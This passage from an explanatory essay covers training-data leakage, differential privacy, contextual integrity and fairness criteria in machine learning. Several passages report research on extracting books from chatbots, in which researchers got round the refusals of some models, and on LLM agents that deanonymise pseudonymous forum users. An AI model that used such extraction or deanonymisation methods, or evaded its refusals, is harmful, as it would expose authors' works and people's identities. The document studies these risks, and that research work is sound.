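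Membership inference is weak on large language models mainly because each document has so little effect on the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to enormous training datasets and to developers often using each text only once. A model's general improvement can also hide the effect. Banaei and colleagues found that their model improved on scientific papers they had not inserted, because it had been trained on more papers of that kind. This improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a paper. A document's effect also fades, and those inserted early kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of that stage of training.

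None of this protects a text that appears many times. When Banaei and colleagues inserted the same paper repeatedly, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the attack began to identify most members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent somewhere between four and eight copies. Collections are also much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test would detect training on the collection four times out of five, if the tester had a closely comparable model. A publisher could use such a test to show that someone trained a model on its archive, even if it could not prove anything about any one article.

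The language-model results should not reassure the lender much. It has only 100,000 records and may train on them dozens of times, which is closer to the conditions under which the older attacks worked.

### Training-data extraction

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce a training record, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has the record. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) credits the first demonstration of extraction on large language models to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a lot of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to be copies. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised text, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the memorised passages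 appeared in only one training document.

The usual test today is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it continues with the other 50. Because a language model normally picks each token partly at random, it is better to measure the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance, the full continuation would have a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

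Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test with the full text of 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when prompted with only the first few words of the opening chapter.

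Commercial chatbots have safeguards against revealing their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. In their best runs on the same Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get round refusals from Claude and GPT, but not from Gemini or Grok. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10 per cent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

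A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written after its training ended. When ten tokens were missing, the model correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and an estimated 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions may have been prediction rather than memorisation. When 50 tokens were missing, the rates were 0.74 per cent for training passages and almost zero for unseen ones.

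The same comparison shows that a model can memorise much more text than anyone could extract from it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, counting a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding older text quoted in the newer book. The figure falls to 55.6 per cent if the probability must be at least 100,000 times that threshold. Yet only 12.3 per cent would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

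Leaks to people who are not looking for them are rarer still. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three models ordinary sentences as prompts and searched the complete training data for copies of the answers. At most 0.03 per cent of the answers were exact copies of at least 50 tokens. The figure was 0.14 to 0.52 per cent when the prompt was the opening of a training document. The models copied more when they had no prompt, but most of that text was software licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the data.

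Extraction and membership inference do not identify the same texts. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership inference attack rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A developer who tests only for recited text could therefore miss a model that reveals who is in its data.

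Famous novels are also a poor stand-in for private letters, because thousands of copies of them circulate online. The evidence suggests that a letter that appears only once in a huge training set is usually safe from extraction. But this gives the person who wrote the letter little assurance, and Carlini and colleagues did extract phone numbers that appeared in only one document.

### A limit on leakage

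Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks people have thought of. It limits how much one record can change what a computation outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single customer's record. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let S be any set of possible results. In the form that *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) sets out, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

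Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result. The number δ allows for cases in which that limit fails, and developers set it very close to zero. If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect on the probability of any result.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would make the attacker answer "member". If the customer's record is in the data, the probability of S is the attacker's true positive rate. If it is not, the probability of S is the false positive rate. So:

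true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the lender trains with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Since e is about 2.718, the attacker can catch at most about 2.7 per cent of the customers. This holds for every attacker, including one who has the model's parameters and every other customer's record. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives a limit of 2,981 per cent. No rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is empty. (The definition also works with D and D′ swapped, which gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that limit is 99.97 per cent.)

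Organisations often choose large values of ε anyway. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. When ε is large, the mathematical guarantee is too weak to be reassuring. The data may still not leak, because the guarantee covers the worst case and real attacks usually do less well, but the organisation has to test for leaks. Auditors often do this by planting unusual made-up records in the training data and looking for traces of them in the model's output.

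The usual way to train a model with differential privacy changes one step of the training procedure. Normally, each record moves the parameters θ in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that record. Private training limits how much each record can contribute to this change, then adds random noise to the total, so the lighthouse keeper's record no longer stands out from the noise. This protects the lighthouse keeper, but it also removes what the model would have learned from the record about other lighthouse keepers.

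Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, measured how much differential privacy reduces a language model's performance. They trained a Google model with a billion parameters under differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They detected no memorisation when they tested about a million samples of its training data, although every earlier model in the same family showed some. But VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a comparable model without the protection scored 39.75. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 51.78 and 71.34. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. Performance drops most on trivia, as we would expect from Feldman's argument, since many trivia answers depend on facts that few documents mention. The drop can also be larger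 for some groups of people than for others.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, its ε of 2 limits an attacker to identifying about 7.4 per cent of the sequences used in training. If someone's text fills two sequences, the effective ε doubles to 4 and the limit rises to about 55 per cent. With three sequences, the formula gives no limit. The training program could also draw the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Someone whose medical history is spread over a dozen web pages therefore gets almost no formal protection, although the million-sample test suggests the actual risk is low.

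*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* raises a different objection, that private training makes trade-offs to provide more protection than many companies need. Private training defends against an attacker who has the model's parameters, but customers of a deployed language model usually see only its answers.

### Is it confidentiality, privacy or both?

There are three common ways to classify this kind of leak. The first is to call it an ordinary loss of confidentiality. The second is to treat privacy as a separate property, which a system can lose without losing confidentiality. The third, used in the NIST taxonomy, is to make privacy the broader category and put confidentiality under it.

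Ordinary confidentiality covers more than it may seem to. The lender did not want strangers to know who its customers are, and a stranger found out. That is an unauthorised release of information under Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, regardless of how the information got out.

Vassilev and colleagues make an observation that seems to count against this. Cryptographic methods can keep training data secret throughout training, even from the people who run the computers. Three lenders could use them to train a joint model without seeing one another's records, but the finished model could still reveal the customers' identities to anyone who queries it. The lenders appear to have kept the records confidential without protecting their customers' privacy.

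But the lenders kept the data confidential only *during training*. A stranger obtained the information afterwards, when the lenders still wanted to keep it secret. The example shows that a safeguard for one stage does not protect the next, but it gives no reason to think the lenders lost something other than confidentiality.

A better objection starts from how computers enforce confidentiality, which is by either allowing or refusing a user access to a file. The lender allows anyone to request a score, so every score it sends out is permitted. No single score reveals that someone is a customer, but a stranger can gradually become more confident that they are. Under the limit of ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure can become at most 73 per cent sure. It is hard to say at what point between 50 and 73 per cent the lender has disclosed something.

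Researchers in information-flow security have spent decades studying what an observer can learn from everything a program outputs, not only which files the observer can open. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a strict standard called noninterference, under which changing the secret inputs must not change anything the public can see. Few useful programs meet this standard. For example, a cash machine violates it by rejecting a wrong PIN, because the rejection reveals that the PIN is some other number.

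Later researchers therefore measured the leak instead of forbidding it. In a version that Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009, the leak in bits is

log₂(chance of guessing the secret afterwards ÷ chance of guessing it before)

A thief who hasn't yet tried a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming it correctly. After one try, the chance is 2 in 10,000 on average, because the try might succeed and, if it fails, there is one fewer number to choose from. The chance has doubled, so the machine has leaked log₂ 2, or one bit. The same formula applies to the lender's model. In the membership game, the attacker starts with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly whether a given customer is in the data. Setting ε = 1 limits the chance afterwards to 73 per cent, so the model leaks at most log₂(0.73 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.55 bits.

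A model breaches confidentiality when it reveals training data that the data's owner wanted to keep secret. Confidentiality can be a matter of degree, so the breach is partial when the leak is partial.

Someone still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. The lender cannot choose zero, because under noninterference no customer's record could affect any score and the model would learn nothing. It has to pick some ε, and the classical definition of confidentiality leaves that choice to whoever controls the data. A lender could decide that ε = 8 suits its business and truthfully report that nothing has leaked beyond what it authorised, even though its customers might have preferred a stricter limit of ε = 1. The case for treating privacy as a separate property is strongest here, and in cases where nothing leaks from the training data at all, such as when a model makes inferences about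 people who were never in that data.

The NIST heading, which also covers stolen models, is convenient for sorting attacks but less helpful for choosing a defence. Vassilev and colleagues point out that differential privacy does nothing to prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. In the extreme case of VaultGemma, Google published all the model's parameters, so nobody needs to steal them, and the differential privacy guarantee for its training data still holds.

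### When is a model anonymous?

A regulator can set the limit instead of the lender. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board responded in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. The answer matters a great deal to companies because EU data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information. Earlier that year, Hamburg's regulator had argued that language models store no personal data, since they contain only numerical relations between fragments of words.

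The Board did not accept that as a general rule and said that regulators must decide case by case. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board listed membership inference and the recitation of training data among the attacks that a developer should test.

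This standard is a matter of degree, like differential privacy, although the Board did not name a value of ε. It also applies to every person in the data, which makes it stricter than a limit on the average risk. Suppose the lender finds that an attack succeeds against 3.8 per cent of its customers. If the lighthouse keeper is always among them, the model may fail the standard because of that one record.

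A later judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), may soften the standard. The EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that is able to re-identify the people, but not for one that has no realistic means of doing so. The case concerned written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy, not a model. If regulators apply the same reasoning to models, the parameters θ could be personal data for the lender, which has customer records to compare them with, but anonymous for a company that has no other information about the customers.

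A German court has gone further in copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues report that, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it found that both memorised text inside a model and the text the model outputs can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. The case concerned song lyrics, and a chatbot's output can show directly that it has memorised them. A credit model outputs only a score, so a regulator would need statistical evidence, such as true and false positive rates, to show that the model holds personal data.

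## Can a system keep every secret and still violate privacy?

A smart meter records a household's electricity use in enough detail to show when people are at home and which appliances they are running. Some American communities objected when utilities began installing these meters. *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) reports that residents worried more about what the data could reveal than about whether the utility would keep it secure. They would have had the same complaint even if no outsider saw the readings, nobody altered them and the power stayed on.

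Brooks and colleagues, writing for NIST, use smart meters to distinguish two kinds of risk. Security risks come from unauthorised activity, while "byproduct" risks come from processing that an organisation planned and permitted but that harms people as a side effect. They point out that security guidance does not cover which new uses an organisation may make of personal data, as long as authorised staff carry them out. Security measures can also create byproduct risks. For example, software that constantly monitors a network for intruders may also reveal a lot about the employees who use the network.

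NIST took decades to reach this view. Its 2010 guide to personal data was still mainly about confidentiality, and according to NIST's *A Peek at Privacy*, the agency took its first steps towards treating privacy as a separate discipline in 2014. It now draws cybersecurity risk and privacy risk as two overlapping circles. The theft of a trade secret falls only in the cybersecurity circle, the theft of the lender's customer database falls in the overlap, and the smart meters fall only in the privacy circle. Lefkovitz and Boeckl (2020) write in *NIST Privacy Framework* that privacy risks can arise by means "unrelated to the loss of confidentiality, integrity, and availability".

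NIST's method for scoring these risks works even when there is no attacker. An organisation lists each thing its system does with personal data that could cause someone a problem, such as embarrassment, discrimination or lost money. It then multiplies the likelihood of the problem by its impact. Scoring the impact is difficult because it falls on other people, as Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025) acknowledge in *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*. NIST's worksheets use the organisation's own costs, such as fines and damage to its reputation, as a guide to how badly people are affected. A harm that its victims never discover may cost the organisation nothing, so this method could easily score it too low.

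### Two sets of privacy goals

NIST has three goals for privacy, which it sets beside the three for security:

- **Predictability** means that people, as well as the system's owners and operators, can make reliable assumptions about what happens to data. An early draft from NIST explains it as a way to avoid "unpleasant surprises". The lender fails if its customers would be astonished to learn who reads their files.
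- **Manageability** means that the organisation can handle data in fine detail, for instance by correcting one entry, deleting another and disclosing only a third. The lender fails if it can only keep or erase a customer's whole file.
- **Disassociability** means that the system does not connect data to particular people or devices more than it needs to in order to work. The lender fails if it keeps names on records that it uses only to count defaults by region.

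In workshop slides from NIST (2014), the third goal was confidentiality. Disassociability later replaced it and is more demanding, because it also limits what the organisation itself can know. A lender can keep outsiders away from its regional records and still fail at disassociability.

European specialists use a different set of goals, which Marit Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost described in 2015. German data-protection regulators have adopted these goals alongside the triad. Unlinkability means that nobody can connect data about a person across different purposes, such as lending and advertising. Transparency means people can understand and check how an organisation processes their data. Intervenability means they can step in, for example to correct a record or stop a particular use of it.

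The two sets look similar but give power to different people. A lender achieves manageability if its own staff can delete a customer's record, even if they never do so on request. Intervenability requires that the customer can get the record deleted.

NIST's goals also appear in the draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The draft, released in April 2025, has a new section on AI that lists estimating "personal attributes" among the ways an AI system can reveal information about people. In January 2026, NIST (2026) said the final version would come out that year. Version 1.1 was still a draft on 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), a page by a company that sells compliance software, so version 1.0, from January 2020, remained current.

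### A smoker who never joined the study

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives the example of a smoker named Mary. When a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, Mary's insurer raises her premiums, whether or not her record is in the study.

If Mary had never taken part in the study, the researchers could not have leaked her record. Differential privacy would not help her either, because it only limits how much one person's record can change a result. If the study had a 99 per cent chance of reporting the link without her record, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 it would have a chance of between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent with it, so the insurer would almost certainly learn of the link either way.

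Dwork intended differential privacy to protect people from harm that comes from taking part in a study, but to leave them exposed to the study's conclusions. Those conclusions can also help people, as when Mary in the parable joins a programme to give up smoking.

A stricter guarantee would rule out useful research. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Dwork later proved that no useful database can guarantee this. In Dwork's example, someone already knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Gross's height, even though Gross is not in the data.

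Mary's case is weak evidence of a privacy violation, because the insurer already knew that she smoked. Her complaint is about what insurers should be allowed to charge for. But suppose she had not told the insurer, and it predicted her smoking from her grocery purchases, using a model trained on a million other shoppers. Differential privacy would protect those shoppers, but the model could still reveal that Mary smokes. Working out a personal characteristic that someone did not disclose is called attribute inference, and language models have made it much cheaper.

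### What language models infer from public text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The commenter never names a city, but drivers associate that manoeuvre with Melbourne. Staab and colleagues also found that the usual defences, removing identifying details from the text and training models to behave well, did not prevent such inferences.

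*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) later tested AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that automatically builds a profile from the posts of a pseudonymous account. It got 85 to 92 per cent of attributes right, but people still had to search LinkedIn by hand to connect a profile with a name.

AI agents can now identify some people from their anonymised posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They used a language model to summarise each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent that could search the web then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one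 and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because someone who links a forum account to a CV is not trying to hide. They also ran an experiment on Reddit, a discussion site, that did not depend on such people. They split each user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them again among 9,781 candidates. With the system set so that 90 per cent of its answers were right, it matched 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A list of ten films can be nearly as distinctive as a name, even though each film reveals almost nothing by itself. Willis Ware made a similar point in 1967 about staff lists, whose individual entries are harmless.

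Removing names is therefore a poor defence. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person, and asked 15 model set-ups to identify the person. The best five succeeded 47 to 48 per cent of the time. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people even without searching the web. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of them. Everyone in the test had publicised themselves online, so the figures would probably be lower for people with little public presence.

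Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, reducing accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had found it during its search, so the person's identity was already in the search records of whoever ran the agent.

A lender could run such an agent on its applicants. If one of them discusses gambling debts on a forum under a pseudonym, the lender could find out without breaking into anything. The forum published the posts, the applicant put a name and an occupation on the application form, and anyone can use a search engine. The applicant kept only the connection between the name and the pseudonym secret, and no database contained it.

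### Repayment data in the marketing department

The lender can also violate privacy with data it already holds. Suppose its marketing staff search the repayment records for customers who have just missed a payment, and send them advertisements for short-term loans at a higher interest rate. The staff have valid passwords, and their managers asked for the search. No outsider sees the records, no record changes, and every system keeps running. But the customers supplied their details to get a loan, not to be targeted when they were short of money.

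Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to help advertisers reach those users. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty to settle the US government's case. The complaint was that Twitter had collected the information for one purpose and used it for another, so the government did not need to show that anyone had stolen it.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong in such cases. (This "integrity" is unrelated to integrity in the triad.) Nissenbaum holds that information always moves within some social setting, such as medicine, friendship or banking, and that each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters of an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission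 principle", which is the condition under which the information moves.

| Parameter | When the customer repays the loan | When the lender advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer | The loan department |
| Recipient | The loan department | The marketing department |
| Person concerned | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Repayment history | Repayment history |
| Transmission principle | To manage this loan | To sell another loan |

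The information is the same in both columns, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle differ. Under this theory, as *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains, a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting, not merely because it carries sensitive text. For example, a doctor can send a patient's test results to a specialist without violating the patient's privacy, even though the results are very sensitive.

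The theory depends on there being norms to consult. Some customers may think it normal for a lender to advertise to them, and a new technology may have no settled norms. An established norm can also be bad. Nissenbaum allows for this by treating a break with the norms as a warning rather than a final verdict, so a new flow can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. If the lender passed records of missed payments to a team that offers struggling customers more time to pay, the recipient would change too, but the flow would be much easier to defend.

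### Do AI assistants respect these norms?

People increasingly let AI assistants write to others on their behalf, so the assistants have to judge which facts belong in which message. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *InferPriv* on routine requests such as booking a hotel or arranging a work dinner. They invented ten users, gave the assistant a memory of 27 everyday facts about each, then added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. In all 950 cases, the assistant could complete the task without acting on those records.

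Huang and colleagues counted a direct leak if the reply named the attribute, and an inferential leak if another language model, playing a curious recipient who saw only the request and the reply, could name it within three guesses. They also ran every task with the sensitive records removed, and subtracted the rate at which the recipient still guessed the attribute.

When they told the assistants to protect privacy, three models hardly ever named the attribute, but recipients could often work it out:

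| Model | Attribute named | Attribute inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

In one example, an assistant books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, so a filter that searches for the word would let it through. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without giving a reason.

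The percentages overstate how often a single message leaks, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away. The recipients were also simulated. The test counts every correct guess as a violation, although some people with diabetes would be glad for a hotel to guess that they have it. It therefore doesn't measure whether recipients ought to have the information, which is the question in contextual integrity.

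Other tests find that the problem is hard to fix through training or reasoning. *CI-Work* (2026), which tests assistants on office tasks, found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning resolved the conflict between being useful and respecting norms. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models showed awareness of privacy norms but behaved differently when carrying out instructions. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to share sensitive facts after they saw other agents do so.

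### Security as one principle among several

European law already treats security as only part of what organisations owe to the people whose data they hold. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lays down these principles:

- **Lawfulness, fairness and transparency.** An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, and has to be open about it.
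- **Purpose limitation.** It may collect data only for stated purposes, and may not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.
- **Data minimisation.** It may hold only what it needs for those purposes.
- **Accuracy.** It has to take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data.
- **Storage limitation.** It may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.
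- **Integrity and confidentiality.** It has to protect data against unauthorised or unlawful processing, and against accidental loss, destruction or damage.

A final principle, accountability, requires the organisation to show that it complies with the others. A lender with perfect security could still break most of these principles. It could ask applicants for their religion without needing to know it, keep their files for forty years, or never tell them how it uses their answers.

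The advertisements fall under purpose limitation. EU law does not forbid a lender to advertise to its customers. Whether the new use of their data is compatible with the old one depends partly on how the purposes are related, what the customers could expect and how the use affects them. Aiming expensive loans at people who have just missed a payment would be hard to justify on those grounds. Customers can also object to direct marketing, and the lender must then stop.

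American federal agencies use a similar list, which descends from a 1973 government report. Brooks and colleagues give its nine current principles, one of which is security.

### Is privacy just confidentiality with a better policy?

A defender of the triad can accept all of these cases and still call them ordinary breaches of confidentiality. The definition of confidentiality doesn't require permission to be a simple yes or no for each person. The lender could authorise its staff to read repayment records only to manage loans. A marketing employee who opened them to choose targets for an advertisement would then be acting without authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of the tax adviser's client involves this kind of policy.

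Computers can express such policies. Under role-based access control, permission depends on a person's job, so a system can refuse marketing staff but cannot distinguish between a loan officer's possible reasons for wanting the data. Attribute-based access control can also consider other facts, including the stated purpose. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) compares the two and finds that only the attribute-based kind can express a transmission principle. An employee can lie about their purpose, just as people can break any policy, but the access still violates the policy even if the software fails to stop it.

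This reply deals well with the advertisements if somebody has written the right policy. Under the classical definition, however, what counts as a breach depends on the wishes of whoever controls the information, and the lender wanted the advertisements sent, so nothing went wrong. To count the search as a breach, anyone defending the reply has to let the customers or the law decide what is authorised. That is reasonable, but "confidentiality" then includes protecting people from the owner of the system, which the National Research Council committee had called a totally different problem.

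The GDPR's wording gives the defender some support, because its security principle covers "unlawful" as well as unauthorised processing. If using data for an incompatible purpose is unlawful, then preventing it is arguably a security duty. But the limits on which purposes are lawful come from the GDPR's other principles, and the security principle requires the organisation to enforce them.

The reply is harder to apply to inferences from public data, because an access policy needs someone who can grant or refuse access, and nobody can refuse access to a public forum. To protect Mary by controlling access, someone would have to stop insurers from reading that smoking causes cancer. Dwork notes that people usually think of lost privacy as a failure to control who gets information, where it goes or how it is used, but that statistical analysis remains a challenge for privacy even when "all these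 control problems are solved".

The defender might answer that the link between the forum user's pseudonym and name is itself the secret, so anyone who infers it has obtained information without permission. This fits the user's wishes, but it turns confidentiality into a rule about what people may infer from facts they are entitled to know, and no system can enforce that rule by guarding a file. The company that supplies the model could refuse to help, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would work, because their method divides the job into harmless-looking steps such as summarising and ranking.

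The law can apply to some inferences once they are made. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation, and that the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data then applies. A lender that recorded an applicant's suspected gambling would also hold personal data, and would need a lawful reason to hold it. These rules restrict what an organisation may do with an inference, however it obtained the evidence.

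The GDPR entitles customers to see the data that the lender holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. If the lender refuses to show a customer their file, it denies them that right without breaching confidentiality. Stronger secrecy can even make access harder. Anderson and colleagues point out that an organisation may be unable to produce a person's data on request if it has encrypted them so thoroughly that it cannot read them itself.

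The defender could also appeal to integrity and availability. If the customer counts as an authorised user, refusing to show the file is a failure of availability, and a debt listed by mistake is a failure of integrity in the ISO sense of accuracy. These two properties cover more than critics of the triad tend to acknowledge. But the argument again works only if someone other than the lender has made the customer an authorised user. The argument also fails to cover a customer who wants the lender to delete an accurate record or stop using it for advertisements. The customer may have a legal right to make the lender stop even if staff can reach the record and no stranger has seen it.

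## Is an unfair model a failure of integrity?

A lender can guard every record it holds, respect its customers' wishes about their data, and still turn down one group of applicants far more often than another. Whether that is unfair depends partly on what we compare. A fairness criterion is a measurable condition on how a model's decisions or errors fall across groups of people. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and three come up constantly:

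- **Equal approval rates.** The model approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates.** Among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would default.
- **Equal predictive value.** Among the people the model approves, the same share of each group repays.

Each criterion has some merit. Applicants who would have repaid care about equal error rates, because error rates determine their risk of being wrongly refused. Loan officers care about equal predictive value, because without it an approved loan is more likely to be repaid in one group than in another. Equal approval rates appeal to people who think past injustice explains why the groups repay at different rates.

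### Two groups of applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90 per cent of the applicants who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 450 |
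| Approved, but would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 50% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 97% | 90% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates and the predictive values are not. Group B's approval rate is 68 per cent of group A's. For comparison, *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes an American hiring guideline under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Yet nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. The records are accurate, the parameters are the ones the lender trained, and every applicant got a prompt answer.

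The lender could try to close either gap. If it raised group B's approval rate to 74 per cent, it would make 740 loans to a group in which only 500 people would repay, so at least 240 borrowers would default. It could instead apply a stricter cut-off to group B. If that cut-off approved 360 of the people who would repay and 10 of the others, 97 per cent of group B's borrowers would repay, just as in group A. But the lender would then refuse 28 per cent of the applicants in group B who would repay, compared with 10 per cent in group A.

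### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict is easiest to see in odds. Before the model does anything, the odds that an applicant would repay are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B. The model approves reliable applicants nine times as often as unreliable ones, which multiplies the odds by nine. Among approved applicants they are therefore 36 to 1 in group A and 9 to 1 in group B. In general:

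odds among the approved = odds in the whole group × (share of repayers approved ÷ share of defaulters approved)

This rearranges an equation from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). Equal error rates make the bracket the same for both groups, so groups that start with different odds must end with different odds, unless the model never approves anyone who would default.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of the Black defendants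 and 39 per cent of the white ones reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70 per cent of the people with a score of 70 per cent repay. The people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who would default. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups repay at the same rate.

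The lender's numbers are enough to show why. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who repay:

800x + 200y = 800

500x + 500y = 500

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is a model that never makes a mistake. Approximate fairness does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a model nearly meets all three conditions, either it is nearly perfect or the groups repay at nearly the same rate. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

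The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and the repayment rates it takes as given may reflect unfair treatment. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay a loan. A lender with equal error rates would still carry that discrimination into its loan decisions.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

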